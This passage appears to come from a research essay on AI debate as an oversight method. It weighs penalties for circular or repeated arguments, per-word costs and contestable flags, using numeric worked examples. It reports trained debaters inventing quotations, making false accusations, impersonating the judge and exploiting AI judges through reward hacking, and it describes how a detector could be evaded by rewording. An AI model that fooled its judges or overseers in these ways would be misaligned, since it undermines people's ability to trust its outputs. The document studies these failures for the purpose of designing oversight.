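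The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, overstates the contrast between people and models. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve. In another test, the researchers used the system prompt to give model judges a true or false belief about each technology, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. Because the effect differed between models, a designer would have to check the particular judge being used.

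That test also shows that a prompt can strongly steer a judge. With a false belief in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. An instruction to discount repetition might therefore make the judge ignore a good point because a debater made it twice. Carro and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

### Rejecting moves and fining circles

A referee works well when a simple program can check the rule. Kenton and colleagues replaced a debater's entire reward with −1 if it failed to produce the required format, which can be checked without interpreting the argument. Circularity is much harder to check. When Yuan and colleagues tried the dialogue game DC, they disagreed with most of their referee's rulings against moves.

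The designer also has to decide what happens after the referee rejects a move as circular. If the debater loses its turn, every wrong rejection blocks a sound argument. If the debater may try again, it can keep rewording the same claim until one version passes. If the referee catches 80% of circular moves, a debater that makes five independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of getting at least one through.

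A penalty based on an argument graph penalises an argument after it is made but leaves it in the debate. A could avoid the penalty by stopping at claim 3 and hoping that the manager assumes the authors were careful. It could also word claim 4 so that the program that extracts the graph records it as new. Because such programs miss some links and add false ones, sound arguments would sometimes be penalised too.

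Suppose one turn in twenty is circular, and a judge penalises every turn that a detector flags. The detector flags 80% of circular turns and 10% of sound ones. In 1,000 turns, it flags 40 of the 50 circular turns and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 70% of the penalties fall on sound turns.

| Circular turns | Circular turns caught | Sound turns flagged | Share of penalties on sound turns |
|---|---|---|---|
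| 1 in 20 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 10% | 93% |

The last row shows that if the penalty makes circular turns rarer, a larger share of the remaining penalties is undeserved.

A penalty can still deter circular arguments when most of the turns it flags are sound. If each flag carries a penalty of 0.1, the average penalty is 0.08 for a circular turn and 0.01 for a sound one, so a debater has reason to prefer the sound one. But sound arguments may need more turns. A's circular defence, with three sound turns and one circular turn, would incur an average penalty of 0.11. An honest defence of twelve sound turns would incur an average of 0.12 and have a 72% chance of at least one false flag.

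### Charging for each turn or word

Penalising length requires no detector, and it avoids mistakes about what counts as repetition because the penalty doesn't depend on content. But as with penalties for recursion, an honest debater may decide that a long argument isn't worth making.

Kenton and colleagues stopped their critic from winning through sheer length by setting word limits and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. But they warn that the limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

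A debater can get round a per-word penalty by raising objections that take few words to state and many to answer. "Nobody tested leap years" is four words long, and A might need forty to explain how the laboratory's tests cover dates. At a penalty of 0.001 per word, B loses 0.004 and A loses 0.04. A per-turn penalty has a different loophole, because B can put ten such objections into one turn.

Penalising extra turns may also discourage useful ones. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the value of extra turns by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting those that a weak judge preferred, as a low-compute substitute for training. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, but on formal proofs the rebuttal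 lowered accuracy. The study used only 28 problems. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A designer therefore can't assume that later turns are either wasted or necessary.

A penalty on extra turns also works only if debaters can tell when another turn isn't worth it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates between ten models and asked each debater privately how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of debates both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told in the prompt that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Debaters this confident would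 keep arguing despite the penalty. These models weren't trained with such a penalty, though, and a debater that was could learn from its losses when to stop, without estimating its chances correctly.

### What training does to the penalty

Training debaters to win can improve results even without a penalty for circularity. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* reports a 4-percentage-point gain in judge accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between 72.6% and 77.3%. But they also describe concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

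Any penalty that relies on a model's judgement gives debaters another judge to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this kind of exploitation outside debate. Small models were trained to solve school mathematics problems, and a fixed AI judge rewarded them without seeing the correct answers. The table shows results for a solver with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps.

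| Judge's size, in parameters | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

When Wang rewarded the same solver for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more. Many of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer in which the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

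A detector for circular arguments would probably have a similar problem. Training would make the 20% of circular turns that it misses at first more common, because they go unpunished. If debaters learned to reword their claims until the detector caught only 20% of circular turns, 90% of its penalties would fall on sound turns, as in the third row of the error-rate table. The designer would have to measure the detector's errors again during training, using debates that people had checked. Larger judges from the same model family were harder to fool in Wang's experiments, so a better detector should help, but even the largest judge in the table accepted more answers without the solver getting more of them right.

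### When an honest debater has to repeat itself

Suppose B asks whether the tests cover two people saving the same file at once, and A changes the subject. B needs to ask again, particularly if the manager has forgotten the question. A penalty for repetition would punish B for A's evasion. If the penalty were large enough, A could avoid any difficult question by ignoring it once.

A fairer rule would let a debater repeat a question without penalty until the other side answers it. Someone must then decide what counts as an answer, but whether a question has been answered is closer to what the designer wants to know than whether it has been repeated. The judging criteria that Prasad and Nguyen used partly resemble this rule. They take account of which arguments a debater has dropped, and they require each debater to quote the claim it is answering. A program that counted repeated words would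 penalise debaters for this quoting. Prasad and Nguyen didn't compare their criteria with any others, so the effect of the criteria is unknown.

Rewarding novelty has the opposite fault. The collaborative prompt of Chen and colleagues asks for two to four decisive tests and two to four quotations in every turn, none of them repeated, so a debater with only one decisive point must find something else to say. If each new point earned 0.05, B could earn 0.15 by mentioning old computers, leap years and translated menus, but nothing by repeating the unanswered question about saving files.

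If a debater gains when its opponent is penalised, it has a reason to make false accusations. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Such a critic could well learn to make false accusations of circularity too. The judge might believe them even when its opponent's claims support one another harmlessly, as two independent laboratory reports do.

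### Flags that the other side can contest

A designer could instead have the detector or the opponent flag a possible circular argument without triggering an automatic penalty. The flag would cite two passages and include an explanation of why they seem to make the same claim. The speaker could reply, and the judge would read the flag and the reply before voting.

In the patch dispute, B could flag claims 1 and 4. As in cross-examination, A would then have to say whether it was relying on other patches, and the manager would learn more from the answer than from a penalty of 0.1.

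In the worked example, a flag from the detector raises the chance that a turn is circular from 5% to 30%. That is enough to justify rereading the turn, but not rejecting it. A judge that always sided with the flag would have the same effect as penalising every flagged turn automatically, and 70% of the penalised turns would not be circular.

Some evidence suggests that judges discount a tactic once they notice it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a manipulative tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

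The quotation checker of Chen and colleagues is a rough precedent for flagging circularity. It marks each quotation as verified or unverified and lets the judge decide how to respond. Removing the checker lowered the average score by only 0.05 points, so even accurate labels may not change many verdicts. A circularity flag would be less accurate than a check for matching text, though the judge might learn more from it.

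Debaters could also forge flags. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. A debater might similarly write that the detector had cleared its argument. The system should therefore show flags outside the debaters' text, where neither side can imitate them.

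Opponents who can raise flags also need a reason not to raise them all the time. Their reputation with the judge may provide one. Arcadia Alignment's critic often named several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and the researchers expected the judge to be suspicious of it by then. A designer could also charge for failed accusations. Suppose a flag earns 1 point if the judge upholds it and costs c points otherwise, and the judge upholds 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. The average gains are:

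- for a true accusation, 0.8 − 0.2c, which is positive if c is below 4;
- for a false accusation, 0.1 − 0.9c, which is negative if c is above about 0.11.

Any deduction between these limits, such as 1 point, rewards true accusations and discourages false ones. The range is wide only because this judge is good at telling them apart. If it upheld half of each kind, no deduction could reward the true ones while discouraging the false ones. Kenton and colleagues found that even a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, so the judge may also reject some of an honest debater's accusations.

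To test whether flags help, researchers could have judges read the same debates with accurate flags, with flags placed at random and with none. If random flags changed as many verdicts as accurate ones, the judges would be reacting to the flags themselves rather than checking the argument.
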